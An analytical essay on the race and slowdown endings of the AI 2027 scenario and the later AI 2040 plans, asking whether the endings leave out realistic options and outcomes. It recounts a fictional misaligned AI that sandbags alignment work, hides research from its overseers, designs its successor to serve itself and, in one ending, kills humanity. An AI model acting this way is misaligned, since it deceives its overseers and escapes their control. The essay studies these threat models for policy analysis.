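# Two-ending AI scenarios and the choice between racing and slowing down

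## The race and slowdown endings of AI 2027, and why there are two

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about the near future of artificial intelligence, told month by month from the middle of 2025 and then year by year to 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, put it online on April 3, 2025. In the story, an American company builds AI systems that take over the company's research, finds signs that the newest one is working against it, and has to decide whether to keep using it. The story has an ending for each choice. In the race ending, the company keeps using the system, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the company goes back to a weaker system whose reasoning people can read, some humans stay in charge, and most people live in comfort.

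A story with two endings can leave readers thinking that there are only two options and two possible results. Whether that criticism of AI 2027 is fair depends partly on the plot, and partly on how it came to have a second ending and what readers were told not to conclude from it.

AI 2027 has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher whose earlier scenario, written in August 2021, foresaw American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research and founded the Center for AI Policy, a policy group. Romeo Dean, then finishing a degree at Harvard, worked on the computing and security forecasts. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them engaging. In *Eli Lifland on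 AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland credits Alexander with much of the scenario's success.

### The story up to the vote

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for whichever American company leads the field, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026, a model named Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than its staff could without AI, and a year later Agent-2 triples the pace. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and from then on the race is close. In March, Agent-3 writes code better than any human. Earlier models reasoned only in English text, but Agent-3 does part of its reasoning in a denser internal format that people cannot read.

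Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed, making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the graders could not tell honest answers from those that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 wants to succeed at tasks and advance AI capabilities, and it treats OpenBrain's rules much as a profit-minded boss treats regulations. It plans to build the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4.

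Nobody at OpenBrain can prove that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-3, which helps monitor it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, which would make sense if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing that work badly. Probes of its internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover, some of them during unrelated jobs. Each finding could have an innocent explanation on its own. The safety researchers circulate a memo asking the company to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent model. Management is interested but hesitates because DeepCent is only two months behind.

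In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, already worried that OpenBrain has grown too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers tell the committee that the project now depends on Agent-4 and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive, and that slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive, feigning neutrality, suggests a compromise in which the company adds safety training and closer monitoring but continues at almost full speed.

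The reader knows more than the committee members do when they vote. AI 2027 has already stated in its September narration that Agent-4 is misaligned and scheming, while the committee has only a few ambiguous test results. The committee has to gamble, and the reader, who already knows the facts, waits to see whether it chooses correctly.

### What happens in each ending

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around one goal, making the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 soon advises much of the American government. A frightened China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but the President turns them down because his side is winning. Through 2028, Agent-5 persuades the American military that it needs AI-run weapons, a Chinese AI makes the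 same case in Beijing, and robot factories multiply. In 2029, the two AIs broker a peace under which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Humans celebrate the end of the arms race, unaware that the real bargain is between two misaligned AIs. By mid-2030, the remaining people are in the way of further building, so Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons, sends drones after the survivors and colonises space.

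In the slowdown ending, the same committee, under public pressure and afraid of misalignment, votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches isolated copies contradicting one another, and shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds Safer-1, which speeds up research about 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4, but thinks in English that its overseers can follow. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without someone noticing, and work on it leads to an aligned model, Safer-2. OpenBrain loses its lead in the process, and the President restores it by forcing the next five American companies to hand over most of their computing power. By April 2028 there is an aligned superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and that summer it makes a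 deal with China's misaligned one. By about 2030, a bloodless coup has brought democracy to China, a world government under American control is forming, and people are settling the solar system.

The name "slowdown" can mislead, because OpenBrain loses only a few months in this second ending. By February 2028 the President has chosen to race China for outright victory, and in April some of the alignment researchers beg for more time to check the newest model but don't get it. The ending isn't plainly happy either, since a committee of some ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AIs. In an appendix on who rules the future, Kokotajlo and colleagues find it plausible that the committee hands its power back to democratic institutions, and also plausible that it keeps that power indefinitely.

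### How the authors wrote them

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next until they reached an end. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They drew on comments from more than 100 readers and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending, and the one they reached was the race ending. Only after finishing it did they write the slowdown ending, because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. That second ending went through several iterations.

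AI 2027 explains in an appendix, placed just before the vote, that its two endings were written using different methods. The race ending follows what seemed most plausible to the authors. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same branching point but chose the result in advance, then looked for the path most likely to lead to humans remaining in control. Both methods are reasonable, but they answer different questions. Readers who skip the appendix have little reason to notice this, because the endings appear side by side and each opens with a 6–4 vote.

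A scenario is a concrete, detailed story of one possible future. It can be offered as a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen or how probable it is, or as a recommendation, which is a claim about what somebody ought to do. AI 2027 presents its scenario as a forecast in a qualified sense. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors wanted it to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail. On the large questions, such as whether the AIs turn out misaligned and how far the government gets involved, they tried to write what they thought most likely. They also made themselves choose specific details they were less sure of, such as one set of goals for the AIs, which Lifland recalls giving a chance of maybe 10 or 20 percent. The date was a similar choice. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence,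 and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Both endings also come after the part of the story in which its authors had most confidence. Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 largely extends trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027, its authors thought the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. The AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercise for outside groups in April 2027 of the story, which it describes as the last period that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The vote comes six months later. A further appendix at that point compares forecasting the moves of a superhuman AI to forecasting those of a much stronger chess player, and mentions that the authors explored many other branches while writing. They say they are not particularly attached to the one they published, and invite readers to write their own from wherever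 they think the story first goes wrong.

### What the authors asked readers not to conclude

The disclaimers in AI 2027 are more specific than most people who cite the scenario suggest. On the front page, Kokotajlo and colleagues state that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that "Our goal is predictive accuracy." In a footnote there, they add that they are not mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy.

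AI 2027 includes an appendix before the vote titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". It states that "we do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch", but adds in parentheses that the authors do endorse some of them, giving the example that "the 'slowdown' choice is better than the 'race' choice". The authors promise policy recommendations in later work and warn that these will be quite different from anything in the story.

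The slowdown ending of AI 2027 closes with a reminder that its authors don't endorse many actions in either ending. They add that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment, meaning how readily researchers can give an AI the goals they intend. It is their best guess at how the world might muddle through, given luck, some nasty shocks, a great deal of alignment work and power struggles that decent people happen to win, but it is not "a plan we actually think we should aim for". They say that many others, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it, and ask those companies to write their own scenarios showing what success would look like.

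These statements are consistent but easy to misread. The authors prefer one answer in the vote at the branch point, but they reject much of what follows from both answers, and they think the good outcome depends on more optimistic assumptions than they would defend. Readers who remember only "this is not a recommendation" will miss the preference, while those who remember only the preference may well mistake the whole slowdown ending for the authors' programme, which they deny twice.

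### Lifland's answer to "Why two endings?"

Sixteen months after AI 2027 was published, AXRP's host Daniel Filan asked Lifland why it included the slowdown ending, when a forecast normally gives one story and the authors considered the race ending more likely. Lifland called it a fair question and said he was trying to remember the biggest reasons, so his answer is a recollection and may be tidier than the original reasoning.

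He first said that the team thought it valuable to ask what the world would look like if things went well, and to show the decision points that separated that world from the other. This fits what the authors had written in 2025. He also said the team worried that a single ending would make people think they were more confident in it than they were. Two endings would show that they considered both outcomes plausible, and would appeal to a wider range of readers.

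One branch of a few thousand words had to serve both purposes, and they are somewhat harder to combine than the answer suggests. A branch can illustrate success under favourable assumptions even if it is very improbable, but to signal uncertainty it has to be a real possibility, and readers will then want to know how likely it is.

Lifland also said the team spent a while trying to write a more robust slowdown ending. In the published one, two or three months of delay are enough to solve alignment. The team wanted a version that would still end well if alignment took much longer, but had trouble producing anything that seemed realistic. A long delay requires China to hold back too, or some other source of time, and they could not find a believable route to either from where their story stood. Filan asked whether the good ending therefore has humanity getting luckier than it should in several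 places, beyond the luck of choosing to slow down. Lifland agreed, and thought all the authors would accept that the people in that ending had too little leeway to be confident things would go well. The luck arguably starts before the vote to slow down, since Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote to September 2027 that it is very plausible nobody would have caught Agent-4 scheming.

The authors looked for a safer ending but left it out because they couldn't make it convincing to themselves. This is useful to know for anyone who suspects a false dichotomy, in which two options are presented as the only ones when others are possible. But it is weak evidence about the world, because it only shows what a few forecasters found believable in 2024 and early 2025. They also started from a story in which the alarm is raised in October 2027 with a rival two months behind, and a different starting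 point might have left more room for a safer ending.

### The five paths of AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published the promised recommendations in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. Its named authors are Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Four of them also signed AI 2027, and the fifth signatory of AI 2027, Alexander, wrote parts of *AI 2040* but is not listed. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, before AI has fully automated AI research, and delay superintelligence until 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen described the aim as spreading the development over many years, maybe a decade, instead of one.

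The new text does not simply swap one happy ending for another. It sets its preferred course against four alternatives, which the authors regard as the main ways the United States could respond, or fail to respond, to superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives short definitions of all five in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), and in substance they are these:

- Plan A, verified international slowdown: the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly, and each can check that the other is keeping to the deal.
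- Plan B, sabotage of China: the United States disrupts rival AI projects to buy itself time.
- Plan C, burning the lead: the leading American side spends whatever head start it has on making its AI safer, without an international deal.
- Plan D, full-speed race: the companies go on to superintelligence as fast as they can.
- Plan S, shutdown: governments halt the development of superintelligence altogether.

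The old endings fit this list fairly well. The race ending is a version of Plan D. Mowshowitz describes Plan C as roughly the AI 2027 scenario with a bit more awareness, and this clearly matches the slowdown ending, where a footnote already says that OpenBrain "burned their lead" by stopping for a few months to rebuild. The other plans have only partial counterparts in AI 2027. American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project in the slowdown ending, but they do not give OpenBrain time for caution. Both endings contain a deal between the United States and China, but the AIs broker it, and only after superintelligence exists. Characters discuss a full halt, but nobody carries one out.

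The team could write the long delay this time largely because it treated the American decision to seek a deal as a premise, which it did not have to show was likely. In announcing the scenario, the AI Futures Project explained that Plan A is what should happen, not what will. Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that America is wise by narrative fiat, while its rivals still have to behave believably. The team does intend the consequences of that premise as predictions, so AI 2040 is a recommendation with a conditional forecast inside it. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, complained that readers cannot easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Mowshowitz reports that many people had the same difficulty, and that Larsen pointed them to a supplement that separates the two.

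Mowshowitz writes that one strong criticism of AI 2027 was that it laid out two scenarios without offering a practical path forward. He likens its slowdown ending to a "hail mary pass" that its authors let succeed to show that success was possible in theory. His account is harsher than Lifland's but similar.

The AI Futures Project's description of AI 2027 has also become more pessimistic. In 2025, AI 2027 introduced the slowdown ending as a more hopeful outcome and said in a footnote that, for most people, the long-run result would be very positive compared with what they expected at the time. On the front page of AI 2040, the AI Futures Project writes that AI 2027 predicted that the race would end in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Readers who first learn of the two endings from that sentence will think both are disasters, although the 2025 appendix allowed that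 the committee might give up its power.

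## Whether the two endings cover the possible outcomes

AI 2027 presents a false dichotomy only if it leaves out a realistic option, or an outcome likely enough that a government or company should consider it when deciding what to do. A missing ending is not a flaw in itself, because anyone can invent another one.

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, calls its scenario "one of many possible futures" on the front page, so it does not assert a false dichotomy. But two vivid endings can still lead readers to overlook other futures, so it helps to know which ones are missing and how probable they are.

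The criticism usually mixes two claims: that AI 2027 gives the United States only two options, racing or slowing down, and that it gives the world only two outcomes, being killed by AI or living comfortably under American leadership. Either claim could be true without the other, because many different actions could lead to the same two outcomes, and two actions could lead to many.

The labels "race" and "slowdown" cover every possible choice, since OpenBrain either slows down or does not, but there is only one story under each. Slowing down could also mean a pause of two months, a treaty that lasts ten years, or a pause during which a rival overtakes. Not slowing down could mean racing with a fifth of the company's computing power spent on safety, or racing while bombing Chinese data centres. Opponents of slowing down mention some of these alternatives to the committee before the vote, including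 military strikes and a last-minute treaty.

### What the endings have in common

The two endings sound more alike in Lifland's summary for AXRP than their reputations suggest. He says that in the slowdown ending the company slows down a bit and switches to a safer way of building AI, and otherwise "things continue pretty similarly". He also calls the deals between the United States and China very similar, except that the American AI is aligned in one of them.

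Four assumptions hold in both endings, so the vote never puts them in question:

- One American company leads. OpenBrain's American rivals start three to nine months behind, and the contest that matters is between OpenBrain and DeepCent.
- Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing humans, lasts about a year.
- Agent-4 is misaligned, so trusting it is a mistake whatever the committee believes.
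- The United States and China reach their deal late, after superintelligence exists, and their AIs negotiate it.

It makes sense to hold these things fixed, because if the endings had different companies, rivals and AIs, nobody could tell how much of the contrast came from the vote. The drawback is that readers learn what the vote does only when all four assumptions hold. Assumptions that are each fairly likely can also be unlikely to hold together. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, all four would hold only about 24 percent of the time. The 70 percent is an illustration, and the assumptions aren't independent (a fast takeoff makes a single leader more likely, for instance), so the true figure could well be higher.

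### A Chinese lead

In *LessDoom*, a blog post published the day after AI 2027 came out, Sergey broadly accepted the scenario's timeline but complained that it left out the main cost of slowing down. He argued that if American labs slow down, Chinese labs become much more likely to win. Anyone serious about a unilateral American slowdown should write the scenario in which Chinese labs win and say how it turns out for everyone else.

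Sergey exaggerates when he writes that the endings ignore this drawback completely. Opponents of the slowdown raise it before the vote, and OpenBrain loses its lead afterwards. The President then restores the lead by commandeering other companies' computing power, but neither ending shows what happens if he does this too late or if it isn't enough.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had already set up most of that ending. DeepCent is two months behind at the time of the vote, and the AI it builds in the slowdown ending is misaligned. If DeepCent had pulled ahead, the most likely result on the scenario's own assumptions would have been an AI takeover that began in China instead of the United States. The race ending already has an AI takeover, but this one matters a good deal to anyone deciding how to vote, because slowing down could lead to the disaster it was supposed to prevent. If DeepCent's AI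 had instead done what its makers wanted, the result would have been a world led from Beijing by people in control of their AI, which neither ending contains.

A commenter on Sergey's post doubted that an American slowdown would help China win. The commenter argued that speeding up pushes the other side to speed up, while slowing down gives it room to slow down too. The two countries might also cooperate, and Chinese leaders have seemed more concerned about the dangers of AI than American leaders have. Even if China did win, the commenter added, this would matter only if its AI obeyed it, since a misaligned AI kills everyone regardless of where it was built, and if China would do more harm with superintelligence than the United States would. The commenter was about 50/50 on that second condition.

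These are reasons to think a Chinese victory is less likely, or less bad, than Sergey supposes. The race ending gives some support to the point about China's intentions, because in it a frightened Beijing offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. Kokotajlo has since made a stronger argument in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He says Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing down the United States slows down China too. This argument applies less clearly to AI 2027, because DeepCent already has a stolen copy of Agent-2 by the time of the vote and would keep that advantage even if OpenBrain stopped work.

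AI 2040 also lacks an ending in which China wins. Its five plans are all courses of action for the United States. In the same interview, Kokotajlo explains that under Plan C, burning the lead, the United States can slow down by no more than a few months, because otherwise China wins. None of the five plans describes what would happen if the United States slowed down for longer.

### Several companies at the front

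Sergey also doubted that OpenBrain would be alone. In April 2025, he counted four labs with models at roughly the same level: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. An AI with a plan to remake the world would have to hide it from the other companies' AIs or persuade them to help. They would probably help only if they were misaligned in the same way.

Gatlen, who made a similar objection in an online response to AI 2027, quotes Alexander's answer. Alexander grants that a technological leader may be only a few months ahead of its competitors, but he expects the intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, to turn even a small lead in time into a big gap in capability. The figures in AI 2027 support this. Agent-4 makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as humans would in a year, so a company one month behind OpenBrain is behind by about four years of human progress.

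Gatlen finds this inconsistent, because the same reasoning should leave DeepCent far behind as well. The theft of Agent-2 and the Chinese government's decision to pool its researchers and send most new chips to one site partly answer this objection. But OpenBrain's American rivals also have ways to catch up. Gatlen points out that they can use the models OpenBrain releases and may get hold of its papers or staff. Google, Meta and xAI also have enough political influence to make the government hesitate before favouring one company.

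So far, the gap between the leading labs has been smaller than AI 2027 predicted. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese consulting firm's guide to the later scenario, reports how the AI Futures Project graded its earlier predictions. The project had predicted a gap of three to nine months, but it turned out to be closer to zero to two. On the front page of AI 2040, the project now writes that it does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead.

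A two-month lead might still be decisive in a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's. Having no lead at all would change the story more, because a committee at one company could vote to shelve its Agent-4 while the other companies carried on with theirs.

### Slower progress, or none

The argument for a single leader therefore depends on how fast takeoff is. At the slow end of the range that Kokotajlo and colleagues gave for 2027, takeoff would last about five years, long enough for a presidential election, several generations of chips and many decisions like the committee's. Neither ending depicts a takeoff nearly that long.

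The date was uncertain as well. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues put their median years for artificial general intelligence between 2028 and 2035. Their scenario sets the vote in October 2027, but some of them thought the technology behind it was more likely than not to arrive in the 2030s.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. The quantities they could measure had moved at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, and a preliminary analysis in July raised that to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers.

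Kokotajlo's median estimate for the length of takeoff was about one year, which matches AI 2027. Lifland, who helped write the scenario, had a median of about two years, so he gave roughly even odds to a takeoff at least twice as long as the one in both endings.

Progress at 65 percent of the predicted pace mostly delays the start of takeoff. How long takeoff lasts depends on how much AI research speeds up once AIs are doing it, which nothing that happened in 2025 could test directly.

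By November 2026, the AI Futures Project had moved back towards the original story. In its Q3.5 Timelines Update, all its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent. If both happened by then, takeoff would be about as fast as in AI 2027. The omission of a slow takeoff is therefore less serious than it looked in February, although the lowest estimate still implies a 65 percent chance that AI won't reach the second milestone before 2028.

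Progress could also stall. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander describes some ways this might happen. AI might need a kind of continuous learning or memory that its improvised scratchpads cannot replace, or a shortage of computing power around 2028 might hold back algorithms more than he expects. He keeps some probability for dates past 2045, partly in case he is fundamentally wrong about everything and partly out of respect for the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly.

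Kokotajlo is more skeptical of predictions that AI progress will stall. He told 80,000 Hours that people had been saying for years that AI was hitting a wall, and that their specific claims had basically always been wrong. He thinks the most plausible remaining obstacle is that AIs need far more examples than humans do to learn a new task. But he doesn't expect this to hold up AI research, because companies can collect huge amounts of data by watching their own staff and AI agents at work.

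That answers people who think AI will stop improving, but it doesn't address slow adoption. Alexander uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and the point at which AI actually does half of them. If the gap is long, AI could be extremely capable while most workplaces change gradually, and the future might never depend on a single vote.

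A gradual future could still be a bad one. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten raised the possibility of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit, and pointed out that ordinary market competition could produce very bad results even without superintelligence. One commenter would have felt better about Plan A if it had given more attention to a world in which AI's self-improvement stalls or slows down. Some other sets of scenarios include such worlds. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, has five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

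### War

In AI 2027, Chinese officials discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, the source of most of the world's advanced chips, and Americans discuss attacking Chinese data centres. But neither ending includes a war between the two countries.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names four sources of catastrophic risk: failure to control AI, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in. In AI 2027, the race ending is clearly a failure of control, and the slowdown ending leaves lock-in possible. The scenario has no ending in which misuse or war causes the catastrophe.

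The AI Futures Project takes war more seriously in its later work. Of the five problems he discussed with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo ranks a third world war behind only loss of control and concentration of power. According to Hamamoto, the risk of war is one of three reasons why AI 2040 calls Plan D, the full-speed race, "atrocious". Once China, Russia and other powers realised that the United States was about to start an intelligence explosion, they would fear economic and military domination and might act before it was too late.

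War also fits badly into a choice between racing and slowing down, because it could be provoked either by a race or by sabotage intended to make a slowdown safe. In the Plan B story, as Hamamoto describes it, cyberattacks on China escalate to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the President is under pressure either to hand control to the AIs or to move closer to war. A war over Taiwan would cut off much of the supply of AI chips, which could cause a slowdown that nobody had chosen.

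### The odds the authors give

*AI 2040* provides a way to estimate how much the two endings leave out, at least in terms of actions. In Lifland's supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*, five of the six authors estimate how likely each plan is to happen, and Hamamoto reproduces the results. The supplement splits burning the lead into two versions. In Plan C, the leading lab slows down for at least a month without domestic regulation. In Plan C+, domestic regulation helps make the slowdown last at least two months.

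| Plan | Odds that it happens, across five authors | Closest match in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | None before superintelligence |
| B: sabotage of China | 8–15% | Cyberattacks in the slowdown ending |
| C+: burning the lead, with regulation | 8–25% | Slowdown ending, in part |
| C: burning the lead, without regulation | 10–20% | Slowdown ending |
| D: full-speed race | 25–50% | Race ending |
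| S: shutdown | Counted under "Other" | None |

The low ends of these ranges add up to 54 percent and the high ends to 125 percent. These totals are meaningless because each combines odds from different people, and only the odds given by one person have to add up to 100 percent.

A sounder method starts with the individual figures for Plan D. Larsen puts it at 50 percent, Kokotajlo and Dean at 30, Greenblatt at 28 and Lifland at 25. Each author's figure for Plan C must lie between 10 and 20 percent. For Larsen, racing and burning the lead total 60 to 70 percent, which leaves 30 to 40 percent for everything else. For the other four, the two plans total 35 to 50 percent, which leaves 50 to 65 percent.

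That count may be too strict, since the President intervenes heavily in the slowdown ending and Plan C+ arguably belongs with it. Including Plan C+ there lowers the remainder to between 11 and 32 percent for Larsen and between 25 and 57 percent for the others. (Larsen's remainder can't go below 11 percent because every author gives at least 3 percent to Plan A and at least 8 percent to Plan B.) Four of the five authors therefore still put at least a quarter of the probability on courses that neither ending depicts, compared with at least half on the strict count.

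By the AI 2027 team's own estimates, the two endings leave out much of what the United States might do. The team made these estimates in 2026 for a decision that comes in 2029 in its newer scenario, and may have believed something different when it wrote AI 2027. Lifland also warns that he is "very much not confident" in the supplement's precise figures, but the conclusion would hold even if they were fairly far off.

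Sources disagree about Plan A's chances. The written summary of the 80,000 Hours interview puts them at 5 to 20 percent instead of 3 to 15. This is most likely because the summary refers to Plan A "or something like it", which would include other deals between the United States and China. Kokotajlo mentions in the interview that there were too many possible deals to fit into one flowchart. The authors also kept revising their supplements until late September 2026, two months after the interview, so the estimates themselves may have changed. The 3 to 15 percent range is better for comparing Plan A with the other plans, since it comes from the same comparison as their estimates.

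### Whether anything in between can last

These points leave open whether there are more than two outcomes, and AI 2027 has a much better defence on that question, because many different paths could lead to the same few outcomes. Suppose that AIs take over AI research, and that progress becomes so fast that a lead of a few months gives overwhelming superiority. Whoever commands the leading AIs can then outproduce, outmanoeuvre or disarm everyone else. The AIs themselves would be in charge if they are misaligned, or the few people who control them if they are aligned. A balance between several powers would not last long, because one would pull ahead or their AIs would make a bargain without consulting anyone. A Chinese victory, a second strong company or even a war would change the path and the particular winners, but either AIs or a very small number of people would still control the world.

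The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument on the front page of AI 2040. It does not expect humans to keep effective control if the race continues. If the companies somehow align their AIs, it argues, a tiny group, or possibly one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months and could use it to take over the world. These outcomes are close to the two in the project's later summary of AI 2027, which are extinction and irreversible concentration of power.

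That summary still has two outcomes, but both now result from the same race. They are opposites in whether people survive, but much less so in how many people have any say in what happens next.

Lifland's estimates in the supplement, as Hamamoto reports them, do not quite fit that pair of outcomes. For a full-speed race, his medians imply a 75 percent chance of takeover by misaligned AI and a 10 percent chance of a great future, which leaves about 15 percent for other outcomes. The same subtraction gives about 20 percent for Plan C and 30 percent for Plan A, though subtracting medians gives only rough figures. Some of these other outcomes are presumably dictatorships, which the summary covers. The 10 percent chance of a great future is harder to reconcile with the summary. Either some races end well without anyone keeping irreversible power, or a great future is possible even when someone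 does, and the summary's wording does not seem to allow for either.

The larger problem is that the defence assumes a fast takeoff. At Agent-4's pace, a two-month lead equals almost nine years of algorithmic progress, and nobody could balance against the leader. If takeoff lasted ten years instead, competitors could copy what worked, employees could change jobs and take their knowledge with them, and governments would have time to respond. A balance of power would then be much more likely to last. The argument that middle outcomes are unstable only works if takeoff is fast, so it can't justify leaving slow takeoffs out of AI 2027.

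Power might stay divided even with a fast takeoff. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* considers how the danger of a great-power war might pass once superintelligence arrives. One country could gain a decisive advantage, or several could use the technology to broker a stable division of power. Power doesn't stay divided in either ending of AI 2027, because the AIs broker deals that lead to a single successor AI in one and an emerging world government in the other.

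AI 2040 suggests that a middle outcome can last if governments work hard enough at it. Under Plan A, dozens of companies in many countries reach the frontier, and AI stays at about the level of top human experts for several years. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. Each country's rival could seize these centres, so both countries would lose their new computing power if either broke the deal. By 2040 in this scenario, humanity has survived without anyone seizing the world, and people share control over AI far more evenly than they did in 2026. The careful move to superintelligence then begins.

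There are good reasons to doubt that such an arrangement would hold. According to Hamamoto, the authors think that even a well-run shutdown under Plan S could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. Alexander worries most that the Plan A deal, which would have to last about eleven years, would move too slowly and fall apart. He points out that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, although the American and Russian treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before the last of them expired in 2026.

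## How each ending joins a choice to an outcome

The Oversight Committee's vote in AI 2027 decides how fast OpenBrain develops AI, but not whether people stay in control of it. A company could race and keep control, or slow down and still lose it. AI 2027 shows only two of the four possible combinations. In one ending OpenBrain races and people lose control, and in the other it slows down and they keep control.

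| | People keep control of AI | Misaligned AI takes control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain races | No ending | Race ending |
| OpenBrain slows down | Slowdown ending | No ending |

Each choice leads to only one outcome in these two endings, so a reader can't tell how much the vote contributed. Slowing down may have saved a project that would otherwise have failed, or alignment may have been so easy in the slowdown ending that OpenBrain would have survived a race as well. To find out, a reader would need to see how each vote turns out under the same starting conditions.

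AI 2027 comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the choice, because both endings start with the same AI (Agent-4), the same committee and the same Chinese rival. But Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment. Some of the difference between the two outcomes therefore comes from those assumptions rather than from the decision to slow down.

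The plot gives a good reason for the vote to matter. In the slowdown ending, the alignment team discovers that Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, the problem of working out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity. Agent-4 had hidden the results so that it could use them to align its successor to itself. If it had them by the time of the vote, it also has them in the race ending, where it builds Agent-5 to serve itself. In that case, both endings involve the same knowledge, and people survive only in the one where they get to use it. The slowdown ending is optimistic in having people understand the discovery and use it to build an aligned AI within months.

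### The chance of success under each choice

A story can't show how likely its own ending was. For that, a reader needs a conditional probability, the probability of an outcome given that a certain choice is made. How hard alignment turns out to be matters a great deal here, and nobody knows it at the time of the vote. The chance of success under a choice is therefore a sum over the possible levels of difficulty:

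P(success | choice) = Σ P(difficulty) × P(success | choice, difficulty)

To get a choice's overall chance of success, one multiplies, for each level of difficulty, the chance that alignment is that hard by the chance that the choice succeeds if it is, then adds up the results. The chances of each difficulty are the same for both choices, because a vote can change only how much time and effort people put into solving the problem, not how hard it is. Time matters because alignment is probably solvable but not in three months, according to the 80,000 Hours summary of its interview with Kokotajlo.

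The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that alignment is easy, meaning a few months of careful work would probably be enough, and a 70 percent chance that it is hard.

| | Success if easy (0.3) | Success if hard (0.7) | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Race | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The chance of success is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 for the slowdown and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02 ≈ 0.16 for the race. Slowing down roughly doubles the chance of success, a gain of about 18 percentage points. A reader who took each ending of AI 2027 as the certain result of its choice would put the gain at 100 points.

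Assuming that slowing down never makes things worse, people keep control in about 16 of 100 possible worlds whether OpenBrain races or slows down. In 66, they lose it either way. The vote changes the outcome only in the other 18, and AI 2027 sets both of its endings in one of those. That makes sense for a story about a decision, but the story can't show how rare such worlds are.

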